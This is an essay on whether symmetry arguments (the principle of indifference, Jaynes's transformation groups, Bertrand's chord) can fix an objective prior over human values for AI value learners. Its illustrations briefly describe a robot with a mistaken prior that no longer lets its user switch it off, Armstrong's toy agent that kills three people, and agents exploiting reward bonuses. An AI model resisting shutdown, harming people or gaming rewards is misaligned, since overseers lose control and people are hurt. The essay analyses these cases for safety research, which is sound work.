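# Can indifference supply an objective prior over human values? Symmetry arguments and where they fail

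## Why would an AI system need a prior over human values?

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which a system infers what people value from evidence about them, instead of pursuing a goal that programmers wrote down in advance. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues for this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* because there is very little chance that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a wrong objective may take pre-emptive steps to make sure it achieves that objective. To infer values from evidence, the system needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the different things people might value before it sees any evidence.

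An old rule for choosing priors is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing known favours one over another. Someone who knows only that a key lies in one of four drawers gives each drawer 1/4. The physicist E. T. Jaynes later extended the rule to harder cases by looking for the symmetries of a problem. If such a rule worked for human values, the designers of an AI system could fix its starting point without putting their own moral opinions into it. But the symmetry the rule needs is much less clear in human values than in the drawers.

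### Candidates and Bayes' rule

A value function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. (Much of the literature says "utility function".) Take three outcomes that might matter to the user of an AI assistant:

- A: the user's sick child recovers.
- B: the user gets $100.
- C: a pebble on a distant beach moves a metre.

One value function assigns 1,000 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C. Another assigns them 0, 1 and 1,000, which would suit a person who cares most about pebbles. Since the user's value function is unknown, the system keeps a list of candidates, the value functions it treats as possibly right, with a probability for each. For an agent that acts over many steps, researchers usually work with a reward function, which assigns a number to the state and action at each step.

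Evidence changes the probabilities through Bayes' rule. For a candidate u and evidence e:

P(u | e) = P(e | u) × P(u) / P(e)

P(u) is the prior. P(e | u), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if u were right. P(e) is the same for every candidate and only makes the results add up to 1. The result, P(u | e), is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

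Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied Bayes' rule to recover a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Their likelihood assumes that the probability of the expert taking an action grows exponentially with the total future reward the action leads to, and one parameter expresses how reliably the expert picks good actions. They suggest several priors. An engineer who is "completely agnostic" can spread probability evenly between a lowest and a highest reward. If most states probably carry negligible reward, a curve with its peak at zero is better. For planning problems, where a few goal states matter a lot, they suggest a curve that is high at both ends. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines a model of the expert with a prior over reward functions.

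An objective prior is more than a menu. It is a prior that anyone with the same information would be rationally required to adopt, so if two engineers know the same things but start from different probabilities, at least one of them has made a mistake. The user has the values she has, whatever probabilities the engineers assign, and even an objective prior may turn out to be inaccurate. *Superintelligence 21*, part of an online discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists two related topics for further research: which prior a value learner should use and which value functions that prior should cover.

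### Dewey's pool and Russell's demand

Daniel Dewey introduced the term "value learner" in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey's agents can learn and maximise a utility function that is unknown at the start, provided the designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. In the passage that LessWrong's *Value Learning* quotes, the designers supply "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each, which depends on the agent's interactions so far. The agent then rates its options by their expected value across the pool.

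Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the rule out. Let w be a way the world might turn out, e the evidence so far, and C(u) the statement that u is the correct value function. The agent picks the action a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u u(w) P(C(u) | w)

The inner sum scores each world under every candidate and weights each score by the probability that the candidate is correct. The outer sum averages these totals over the worlds the action might lead to.

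Armstrong's example is an agent split 50–50 between two candidates, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it acts without asking anybody, the cake is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it kills three people. Armstrong devised the example to study agents that manipulate their own learning, but it also shows how much the weights matter. The same agent would bake the cake if it gave the death-counting candidate a probability below 1/4, and the formula does not determine whether that probability should be 1/2 or 1/5.

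Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) comes closest to a rule for the prior. Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, who works for Harriet and learns her preferences from her choices. Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 12¢, but Robbie starts out certain that the figure lies between 25¢ and 75¢. More evidence won't correct him, because Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by a likelihood, so a candidate that starts at zero stays at zero. Robbie ends up sure of 25¢, the nearest value he had not ruled out, and from then on he has no reason to ask permission or to let Harriet switch him off.

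Hence Russell's demand: "Always allocate some probability, however small, to preferences that are logically possible." He means it broadly. Harriet might pay to be rid of staples, or value paperclips at 12¢ on weekdays and 80¢ at weekends. She might care about something that is on nobody's list, like the colour of the sky, and a robot with a list of ordinary climate concerns would turn the sky orange if that improved the sea level slightly. Russell knew of no working system that could handle an unlimited number of such unknown concerns. (Where the candidates form a continuum, like all prices from 0¢ to 100¢, no distribution can give every single one a positive probability. The demand then has to mean a positive share for every small interval.)

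The demand settles which candidates get weight, but not how much each one gets. A designer who puts 0.999999 on one candidate and divides the rest among the others has complied. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, quotes Russell's sentence with approval and writes that an agent he designed in 2012 already meets it "using Bayesian logic". Bayesian logic can't be the whole answer, because Bayes' rule takes the weights as an input.

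Russell has a reason not to worry much about the exact figures. He argues that as long as Harriet's true preferences start with some probability, Robbie will become more accurate as he becomes more certain. This is reassuring about the long run if relevant evidence keeps coming, but the robot also acts in the meantime. In another of Russell's examples, Robbie can book Harriet an expensive hotel, and he thinks its net value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere from −40 to +60. The average is +10, so if he has to choose alone, he books it. If the range ran from −60 to +40, the average would be −10 and he wouldn't. Russell gives no argument for the even spread or the range, and he doesn't need one to show that Robbie does better by asking Harriet first. With the original range, asking is worth +18, compared with +10 for booking alone. With the shifted range, asking is worth +8, compared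 with 0 for dropping the plan. So a system that can easily ask gets some protection from a poor prior. Russell adds that Harriet's time is valuable too, and a system can't ask about everything.

If the demand leaves the weights open, someone has to supply them. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell suggested that machines could build a general prior by reading books. That prior would be based on evidence about people, whereas the principle of indifference is meant to provide weights without any such evidence.

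### A child, $100 and a pebble

We can try the principle on the three outcomes above. For simplicity, we consider only the order in which the user ranks them, not how much better one is than another, and we allow no ties. This leaves six candidate orders. "ABC", for example, means that the child's recovery comes first, the money second and the pebble last. The system has no evidence about this user yet, so it gives each order a probability of 1/6, which satisfies Russell's demand for this small set.

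Now the user is offered either $100 or having the pebble moved, and takes the $100. If we assume for now that people always choose what they rank higher, the likelihood of this choice is 1 for the orders that put B above C and 0 for the others.

| Order, best to worst | Prior | Puts B above C? | Posterior | Puts A above B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1/6 | yes | 1/3 | yes |
| ACB | 1/6 | no | 0 | yes |
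| BAC | 1/6 | yes | 1/3 | no |
| BCA | 1/6 | yes | 1/3 | no |
| CAB | 1/6 | no | 0 | yes |
| CBA | 1/6 | no | 0 | no |

Before the user chose, three of the six possible orders ranked her child's recovery (A) above $100 (B), so the probability that she preferred A to B was 1/2. Her choice of $100 over a pebble's moving (C) leaves only the orders ABC, BAC and BCA. Only the first ranks A above B, so the probability falls to 1/3. The system now assigns a probability of 2/3 to her preferring $100 to her child's recovery, solely because she preferred $100 to a pebble's moving.

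The inference has gone wrong somewhere, although the arithmetic is correct. Allowing for mistakes doesn't fix it. If the user picks the outcome she ranks lower one time in ten, the probability that A beats B still falls, to about 0.37. The evidence was also sound, since practically everyone would take the money.

A second prior gives ABC and ACB 0.49 each and the other four orders 0.005 each, so every order still has some probability, as Russell demands. The chance that A beats B starts at 0.985 and falls to 0.98 after the same user makes the same choice. Most people would call this the sensible reaction, but whoever chose the 0.49s already had a view about parents and children, and an objective prior was supposed to make such views unnecessary.

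The mistake may be that the system counted itself ignorant even though it could read the words "sick child", or that it counted orders when it should have counted something else. It may also be that the system treated the three outcomes as unconnected. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure, obscured by simple utility functions, that lets an observer infer some of a person's values from others. Or 1/3 may be the right answer for a system that knows nothing, and look absurd only to readers who know a great deal. The example alone doesn't show which diagnosis is right.

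Assuming that the user has a settled ranking of values also makes the system's job easier than it would be in practice. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) cites the philosophers Dewey and Tufts, who in 1936 distinguished people too weak-willed to act on their judgments from people who don't yet know how to reconcile their own values. Evidence about the second kind of user's values would be even harder to interpret.

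### Where behaviour cannot separate the candidates

How long does a bad prior do damage? Dividing Bayes' rule for one candidate u by Bayes' rule for another, v, gives the answer:

P(u | e) / P(v | e) = [P(e | u) / P(e | v)] × [P(u) / P(v)]

The odds after the evidence are the odds before it, times the ratio of the likelihoods. When two hypotheses u and v make the evidence equally probable, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. For example, the orders ABC, BAC and BCA all put B (money) above C (pebbles), so even if the user took money over pebbles a thousand times, the three orders would keep the proportions the prior gave them.

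One question about the child would settle this case, but learning a full ranking of outcomes takes many more. If a system starts with equal weights on every possible ordering of a thousand outcomes, it needs more than 8,500 yes-or-no answers on average to find the right one, whichever questions it chooses, and the real world has far more than a thousand outcomes. A system that can only observe behavior is worse off, since a parent may never face a choice between $100 and her child's recovery.

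Research on learning from behaviour has the same limit. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which the expert's behaviour has at least three reasonable explanations, each with the high reward in a different state. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the task "ill-posed" because there might be infinitely many reward functions for which the expert's behaviour is optimal. The Bayesian method retains all of them, provided the prior gave them some weight (*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The prior alone then determines how the probability is divided among candidates that predict exactly the same behaviour.

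The prior affects what the system does because the system acts on an average over candidate reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when a system has to commit to a policy under uncertainty, the best policy is the one that is optimal for the mean reward function, with each candidate weighted by its posterior probability. Russell makes a related point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. If nothing can resolve the uncertainty about the objective, the system can treat the average as its one definite objective. (He stresses that this fails when more evidence might come, which is why his machines keep asking.) When behaviour can't separate the candidates, their relative weights in that average come from the prior. Suppose an outcome scores 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last, and the three surviving orders get equal weights. The $100 then averages 5/3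 and the child's recovery averages 1, so a system that must now choose between them for the user takes the money.

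## How do transformation groups extend the principle of indifference?

The value learner gave each of the user's possible rankings a probability of 1/6, following a rule more than two hundred years old. Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the total number of cases, provided the cases are equally possible. By this he meant cases "whose existence we are equally uncertain of" (translation quoted in Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference*, 2008). According to the review *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), the idea already appears in Thomas Bayes's work of 1763. It was called the "principle of insufficient reason" until the economist John Maynard Keynes renamed it the principle of indifference.

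Keynes also collected problems with the principle. Suppose a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no reason to favour any of the three. The probability that he comes from France is then 1/3. But if we group Ireland and Great Britain as the British Isles, and have no reason to favour the British Isles over France, the probability becomes 1/2. One could answer that the three countries are the natural division. That answer is harder to give when the possibilities form a continuum, and the best-known example is a problem about a circle.

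### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked his readers in the 1880s to draw a chord of a circle at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? (Bertrand asked about shorter chords. Later writers turned the question round.) If the circle has radius R, a chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint lies less than R/2 from the centre. Bertrand spread the probability evenly in three ways:

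- **Over distances.** A chord can lie at any distance from 0 to R from the centre. Half of that range is below R/2, so the answer is 1/2.
- **Over angles.** Put one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle. The chord can leave that corner at any angle within 180°, and it is longer than the side if it runs inside the triangle's 60° corner. The answer is 1/3.
- **Over midpoints.** The chord's midpoint can lie anywhere in the disc. The part of the disc within R/2 of the centre has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

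Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed, and it has more than three possible answers. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference requires only that rotating the circle leave the distribution of chords unchanged here, and for every number p between 0 and 1, some distribution meets that requirement and gives the answer p.

### From one problem to an equivalent one

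Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, started from a requirement that is hard to dispute: if we have the same prior information in two problems, we should assign the same prior probabilities in both. This is close to the definition of an objective prior, except that it compares two problems instead of two people. Jaynes took a problem, changed it in a way that makes no difference to someone with the given information, and treated the result as a second problem. The two priors must then match, which can be enough to determine them.

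The simplest case is a key in one of four drawers. If someone who knows nothing about the drawers renumbers them, she still faces the same problem, so her probabilities must stay the same under every renumbering. She must therefore assign 1/4 to each drawer.

Laplace would have given the same number, but by different reasoning. Jaynes called his reasoning indifference between problems rather than between events. Judging two events equally possible relies on intuition, which can be badly wrong, as Bertrand's chord problem shows. Jaynes thought that whether two problems are equivalent depends only on how they are stated.

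The method is more useful when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose a scientist receives a list of instrument readings, but the sender has lost the note that gave the units and the zero point. The readings scatter around an unknown centre μ with an unknown width σ. She knows the shape of the scatter, a function h, so the probability density of a reading x is

(1/σ) h((x − μ)/σ)

She needs a prior density f(μ, σ). Jaynes derives it as follows.

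1. Shift and stretch everything: μ′ = μ + b, σ′ = aσ, and x′ − μ′ = a(x − μ), with a greater than 0. The new readings x′ have the same density as the old ones, with primes on all the letters.
2. Let g be the prior for μ′ and σ′. If it expresses the same beliefs as f, every region has to keep its probability. The stretch makes each small region a times as large, so the density falls by that factor: g(μ′, σ′) = f(μ, σ)/a.
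3. The scientist knows no more about μ′ and σ′ than about μ and σ. By the requirement, f and g are then the same function, and so f(μ, σ) = a f(μ + b, aσ) for all a and b.
4. Setting a = 1 gives f(μ, σ) = f(μ + b, σ) for every shift b, so f doesn't depend on μ. That leaves f(σ) = a f(aσ). Setting σ = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a.

So the prior is f(μ, σ) = const/σ. It is flat in μ, and it gives the same weight to σ between 1 and 10 as to σ between 10 and 100. Step 2 holds for any change of variables, and the claim about ignorance enters in step 3.

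The physicist Harold Jeffreys had already proposed 1/σ for any quantity that must be positive. Jaynes's derivation rests on the narrower reason that σ is a scale. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) describes how Jeffreys first saw such priors as the unique representation of ignorance and later saw them as a convention.

The resulting prior is improper, meaning that no constant can scale its total to 1. The weight that 1/σ gives to the range from s to t is ln(t/s), which grows without limit as t goes to infinity and also as s goes to 0. The flat weight on μ has an infinite total too. A different function h wouldn't help. If every shift leaves the probabilities unchanged, μ is as likely to lie between 0 and 1 as between 1 and 2, or between 2 and 3, and so on, and infinitely many equal probabilities add up either to 0 or to infinity.

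An improper prior can still lead to a proper posterior. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), this requires the likelihood times the prior to have a finite total, which one has to check each time the prior is improper. Jaynes offered two ways to think about an improper prior's infinite total. The first is that nobody is ever that ignorant. Moving an experiment from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula would change any earthly problem, so the symmetry argument applies only within the range where the scientist has no idea. The second, which he preferred, is that the symmetry supplies a baseline, to which one adds whatever else one knows.

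In another of Jaynes's examples, the method gives a different prior from Laplace's. A chemist finds an unlabelled compound and wants the chance θ that a sample of it dissolves in water. Laplace would spread probability evenly over θ from 0 to 1. After one sample has dissolved, that prior gives only a 2/3 chance that the next will, although any chemist would be nearly certain. Jaynes imagined a population whose members have conflicting information and hold many different opinions about θ. If they all receive the same new evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds θ/(1 − θ) by the same factor. Jaynes argued that if the population was in total confusion beforehand, the spread of opinion should look the same afterwards. This gives a prior proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is also improper and is concentrated near 0 and 1. After one sample dissolves, almost all the weight is on the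 compound being soluble.

In this scheme, Laplace's uniform prior is the posterior after one success and one failure. According to Jaynes, it suits a person who already knows that both results are possible. Two people who both call themselves ignorant of θ can therefore need different priors, so they have to state much more precisely what they don't know.

### What a group can and cannot settle

The shifts and stretches form a transformation group because combining two of them gives another and each can be undone. Jaynes gave a rule for when such a group is enough to fix the prior, based on counting parameters. Here the group has two parameters, the shift b and the stretch a, and the problem has two unknowns, μ and σ. When the numbers match in this way, the group can carry any pair of values to any other pair, and the prior is unique up to a constant. If the group has fewer parameters than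 the problem, it only partly fixes the prior. For example, if the scientist knows what the zero point means but not the units, so that only stretches leave her problem the same, the argument gives k(μ)/σ, where k can be any function and she has to choose it on other grounds.

In his conclusion, Jaynes also restricts the method, for continuous quantities, to problems whose statement "suggests some definite transformation group". Saying only that someone is completely ignorant is too vague to define a mathematical problem. Jaynes was optimistic about meeting this condition, which he thought was largely a matter of stating problems more fully than people usually do.

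A designer who wants an objective prior over human values has to find changes that leave her problem the same, and she has to find enough of them to determine a single prior.

### Straws on a five-inch circle

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) applied the method to Bertrand's chord and got a single answer. He pictured the chord as a long straw tossed onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand had not said which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or where it lies, so Jaynes reasoned that if the problem has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on them.

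Let f be the probability per unit area that the chord's midpoint lies at distance r from the centre, in direction θ. Each of the three kinds of change further narrows the possible forms of f.

*Rotation.* Two observers who face in different directions have the same problem, so f depends only on r.

*Scale.* Draw a smaller circle inside the first, with the same centre. A straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one, and each circle poses Bertrand's problem. For the two answers to agree, f must have the form

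f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

where q is some positive constant. The probability of a longer chord is then (1/2)^q. The even spread over distances has q = 1 and the even spread over midpoints has q = 2, so both survive. The even spread over angles has a density of another shape and drops out. If it held for one circle, it would fail for a smaller circle inside it.

*Translation.* If the circle is moved a small distance b, a straw whose chord had its midpoint at distance r from the old centre now forms a chord with its midpoint at distance |r − b cos θ| from the new one. Since these are the same straws, the two sets of midpoints should have equal probability. This holds for every set of straws only if r^(q−1) always equals |r − b cos θ|^(q−1), which requires q = 1.

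The probability of a longer chord is therefore 1/2. Translation alone would have been enough to establish this, and the other two changes are compatible with it. Jaynes wrote that the problem would have had no solution if they had been incompatible.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. They sorted the chords from 128 successful tosses into ten classes by length, and the counts fitted the predicted distribution very closely. Jaynes argued that a state of knowledge should match a frequency in this case because any other distribution of straws would give different results on circles in slightly different places. The thrower would need far finer control to produce that on purpose than someone who can barely hit the circle has.

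Henri Poincaré had reached the same distribution in 1912 by looking for one that stays the same when the plane moves or turns. Jaynes thought people had ignored Poincaré because he gave no reason why random lines should have this property. Jaynes's own reason was that Bertrand had not specified the position of the circle. He notes that Bertrand also didn't specify the colour of the circle or the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay, and says that such omissions are no help unless somebody had thought they might matter, so someone still has to judge which omissions count.

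### Darts, spinners and falling sticks

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, questioned whether the straw is the right picture of a random chord by keeping Jaynes's three symmetries and changing how the chord is chosen.

First he replaced the straw with a dart that has a straw attached. The dart lands somewhere in the circle, and the thrower turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. Moving the circle a little does not change where the dart lands, so the probabilities stay the same only if the dart is equally likely to hit regions of equal area. This gives q = 2 and an answer of 1/4.

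To derive the answer 1/3, Drory imagined an experimenter at the centre of the circle who spins a needle, walks to the edge in the direction it points, spins it again and draws a line along it. The direction she faces for each spin is unspecified. If the answer can't depend on those directions, both angles must be uniformly distributed.

Drory also ran an experiment, balancing a pointed stick upright on the edge of a circle and letting it fall 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (33.9%) were longer than the side of the triangle. If Jaynes's probability of 1/2 had applied, about 181 would have been longer. Drory concluded that Jaynes had chosen the straws first and that this choice determined what "moving the circle" meant in the equations, so the straw-tossing did not confirm an abstract argument about chords.

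Jaynes could reply that Drory's procedures bring in information that Bertrand never gave. Where a tossed straw lands doesn't depend on the circle, but the person with the dart must look at the circle to know how far to turn the straw, and the person with the needle must start from the circle's centre. The needle argument also needs more than Jaynes's rotations, which turn the whole picture and so change both of the experimenter's directions together, whereas Drory lets her turn separately before each spin.

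This is a fair defence if Bertrand's question was about lines that happen to cross a circle, as Jaynes described it. But in the translation Shackel gives, Bertrand wrote, "We trace at random a chord in a circle." A person who traces a chord in a circle is looking at the circle. The defence therefore depends on how we read Bertrand, and we can't use the symmetries to decide which reading is right. Drory still thinks the method is useful for a physicist who knows how the chords are produced and wants their distribution, in which case the symmetries are facts about the apparatus.

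In *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, Shackel (2007) sees only two ways to rescue the principle from Bertrand's chord paradox. One is to split Bertrand's question into several questions with one answer each, and the other is to show that it is a single well-posed question. Jaynes tried the second, but Shackel argues that he solved only a special case. Jaynes's translation step uses one straw to link a chord in one circle with a chord in another. Bertrand's question is about any circle, and it doesn't say that choosing a chord in one circle also chooses one in another.

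Jaynes's best answer is probably his openly stated presumption that a problem has a solution until somebody proves otherwise. People don't usually pose a problem unless they think it has a solution, so he thinks we owe them this presumption as a courtesy. Shackel admits that he has no such proof, and that the attempt to make the problem well posed may be impossible to refute conclusively, but he sees no reason to expect it to succeed. Jaynes needs the presumption because we can infer something about the answer from the absence of a stated position for the circle only if there is a definite answer. The presumption may be reasonable in a puzzle book, but it is much less helpful for values, where the dispute is about whether a single correct prior exists.

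### More ignorance, more symmetries

Drory's and Shackel's objections leave open the possibility that stating the problem carefully would repair the method. Norton argues that the method fails when there is hardly any information, which is when someone would most want to use it.

One of his examples is a glass with an unknown mixture of wine and water. We know only that the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. If we spread probability evenly over that ratio, the chance that there is more wine than water is 1/3. But the ratio of wine to water also lies between 1/2 and 2, and spreading probability evenly over it makes the same chance 2/3. We have no reason to call either ratio more natural, since swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns each description into the other.

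Indifference between problems does better, since it requires a prior that stays the same under the swap. If x is the ratio, a density proportional to 1/x satisfies this requirement and gives the sensible answer, 1/2. But this symmetry alone is too weak to pick out a prior, because many other densities satisfy it too. One can choose nearly any shape for ratios above 1 and let the swap determine the density below 1.

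Adding more symmetries doesn't reliably help. Suppose we know only that a number x lies between 0 and 1. We could just as well describe the situation by x′ = 1 − x, which also lies between 0 and 1. Applying this change twice gives x again, so the two descriptions are on an equal footing. Norton points out that many other changes have the same property, such as x′ = 1 − √(2x − x²), which turns 0.2 into 0.4 and 0.4 into 0.2.

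No prior can stay the same under both changes. The change 1 − x turns the numbers below 0.2 into the numbers above 0.8, so such a prior would have to make these two ranges equally probable. The other change turns the numbers below 0.2 into the numbers above 0.4, so these ranges would have to be equally probable too. Being above 0.8 would then be exactly as probable as being above 0.4, so the range between 0.4 and 0.8 would have probability zero. Starting from numbers other than 0.2 gives other ranges with probability zero, and together these ranges cover every point between 0 and 1. The total probability would therefore be zero, but a probability distribution must total one.

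Each thing we don't know adds another change that leaves our problem the same, and so another equation the prior has to satisfy. With enough ignorance, no prior satisfies them all. Using an improper prior does not avoid this problem, since the argument assumes only that the numbers below 0.2 have finite weight, and a weighting with no finite total on any such range would be useless anyway. Norton concludes that complete ignorance is a state of belief but not a probability distribution.

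Jaynes anticipated this problem at the end of his 1973 paper, where he takes up a version of the wine-and-water puzzle and says that he doesn't know how to apply his method to it. He suggests that "the invariance group is too large, and no solution can conform to it". He also calls it a major weakness of statistics that nobody knows how to tell in general whether a problem is well posed. Norton notes that this admission is missing from Jaynes's 2003 book, which says instead that complete initial ignorance is too vague to define a problem. Norton finds that circular. The 2003 position was not a new retreat, since Jaynes had said almost the same thing in 1968.

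Jaynes would presumably reply to Norton that nobody would state a real problem in which 1 − √(2x − x²) is as good a description as x. If x is the fraction of a glass that is wine, it has a meaning that the square-root expression lacks. I think this is right, since most real problems do come with some structure, but the reply uses knowledge of what x is. It therefore gives us a reason to trust the method when we know a good deal about a problem's structure, but doesn't support a prior that needs no knowledge.

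Norton also doubts the step that leads to 1/σ. In Jaynes's version with two observers, one may measure a time in minutes and the other in seconds, and Jaynes says that both are in the same state of knowledge. Norton objects that the two descriptions are not perfectly symmetric, because the observers know that one number is 60 times the other. This objection seems weaker to me. Knowing the factor of 60 doesn't tell either observer whether the time is long or short. Norton grants that Jaynes's assumption is plausible, but complains that the method was supposed to deliver more than plausibility.

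### Averaging over the ways of choosing

Since nobody knows how the chord is chosen, one could be indifferent about that too and average over all the ways of choosing it. Shackel (2007) rejected this approach because there are infinitely many ways to give the methods "equal" weight, and they produce different averages, so the paradox recurs in the choice of weighting. Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi nevertheless proposed such an average in 2014, which gave a probability of 1/2 for the straw. Shackel (2024) criticised their construction and offered his own solution, which restricts the cases to which the principle of indifference applies.

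Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, answers that the choice of weights matters less than Shackel thinks. Suppose the circle has radius 1, and we measure how far across it the straw lands, from 0 at one side to 2 at the other. The chord is longer than the triangle's side if this distance is between 1/2 and 3/2. Each way of tossing straws is a probability distribution over these distances. If we divide the range into n equal pieces, and the weights on the ways of tossing favour no piece over another, then each piece has an average probability of 1/n. The average is therefore an even spread whatever the weights are otherwise, and the probability that the chord is longer than the side is 1/2.

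The argument relies on the pieces having equal length, and Sassoli de Bianchi proves that this assumption can't be dropped. If we also allow changes that squeeze some pieces and stretch others, no probability distribution stays the same under all the changes. Rearranging equal pieces already forces the even spread, which gives distances from 0 to 1 a probability of 1/2. Squeezing that range into 0 to 1/2 would give the shorter range a probability of 1/2, but the even spread gives it 1/4. He therefore concedes Shackel's point that indifference can't produce a notion of size by itself.

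Up to a constant factor, there is only one way to measure sets of straight lines that stays the same when the plane is shifted or rotated, and it leads to Jaynes's answer of 1/2 for Bertrand's chord problem. Other ways of choosing a chord weight the lines differently. Choosing two endpoints independently and uniformly on the circle gives 1/3, and choosing a midpoint uniformly in the disc gives 1/4. An indifference prior over value functions would also need a way to measure sets of them, and it would have to come from the transformations that leave a value function's meaning unchanged.

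## Which changes leave a value function's meaning intact, and do they fix a prior?

The value function that assigns 1,000 to the child's recovery, 1 to the $100 and 0 to the pebble describes the same user as one that assigns them 2,007, 9 and 7. Each number in the second set is twice the first plus 7, just as a Fahrenheit temperature is 1.8 times the Celsius one plus 32. Nothing about the user favours either set, so a prior should treat them alike. This looks like the kind of symmetry that Jaynes's method requires.

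### The same preferences in other numbers

Gambles show what the numbers mean. Offer the user either $100 for certain (B) or a gamble that gives her child's recovery (A) with probability p and a moved pebble (C) otherwise. At some value of p she doesn't mind which she gets. The two options then have the same expected value, so u(B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C), and

p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C))

With the numbers 1,000, 1 and 0, p is 1/1,000, so she would give up the money for any chance of recovery greater than that. With 2,007, 9 and 7, p is 2/2,000, which is the same. Any positive affine transformation, which replaces u with au + b where a > 0, leaves p unchanged because b cancels in the subtractions and a cancels in the division.

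No other change preserves all her preferences between gambles. Changing 1,000, 1 and 0 to 1,000, 999 and 0, for example, keeps the ranking but raises p to 0.999, so a user with those values would take $100 over a 99% chance that her child recovers. Once we pick numbers for A and C, with A's higher, her p determines the number for B, and a corresponding probability would determine the number for any other outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this holds for any agent whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions.

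### Rewards that arrive step by step

Reward functions allow a further change, called potential shaping. It assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to a state s′. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

Suppose a robot fetches medicine, γ is 0.9, and the potential is 10 at the pharmacy and 0 everywhere else. Entering the pharmacy then adds 9 to the robot's reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 10, which is worth 9 after one step of discounting, so the two changes cancel. If the robot stays longer, it loses 1 at each step and the changes still cancel. In general, the discounted changes over any course of events that starts in state s₀ add up to −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every total the robot could earn from a given start, as b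 does in an affine transformation.

A bonus of 9 for entering, with no penalty for leaving, could change the best policy, because the robot could collect it repeatedly by walking in and out. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known "bugs" in training to bonuses that don't come from a potential. They proved that potential-based shaping and positive scaling always preserve the best policy, and that no other change is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the environment.

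Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued many more changes to a reward function, according to what each one preserves. Some preserve only the best policy and may reorder all the others. Some preserve only the order of the rewards. If we ask for the same preferences between all gambles over courses of events, what remains is shaping and positive scaling, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. (If the robot may start in different states, and gambles can mix the starts, they must all have the same potential.)

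One change in the catalogue moves reward between the places where an action might take the agent, while keeping the action's average reward the same. This preserves preferences only if the chances of landing in each place stay fixed. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where each move has an equal chance of going straight or veering diagonally to either side. Their first reward function gives 1 for landing anywhere to the right. Their second gives −1 for landing directly right or down-right and 3 for landing up-right, an average of 1/3. On the slippery grid both favour going right. If the grid stops being slippery and every move goes straight, the second gives −1 for going right and 1 for going left. A prior that had to treat the two reward functions as one candidate would therefore build in an assumption about how slippery the grid is.

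### Counting parameters

Jaynes's method fixes a prior only if the group has as many parameters as there are unknowns. A value function over n outcomes has n unknown numbers, but the affine group has only two parameters, a and b.

The prior that this group allows can be written down. Any value function that isn't constant has the form u = m + s·w, where m is its average over the outcomes, s is its size (how far the numbers lie from their average) and w is the pattern that remains, with average 0 and size 1. An affine transformation turns m into am + b and s into as, and leaves w alone. Since it stretches both m and s by a factor of a, a prior density f that stays the same under every such change must satisfy

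f(m, s, w) = a² f(am + b, as, w)

Choosing a = 1/s and b = −m/s gives f(m, s, w) = k(w)/s², where k can be any function. The symmetry therefore determines how the prior depends on m and s, which carry no information about preferences, but it doesn't constrain how the prior weights w, which carries all of that information.

For the scientist with the unlabelled readings, a shift turned a centre of 3 into a rival hypothesis, a centre of 5, so the symmetry linked their weights. An affine transformation only rewrites the same candidate value function in different numbers, so it gives no reason to weight the devoted parent and the lover of pebbles equally, or in any other proportion.

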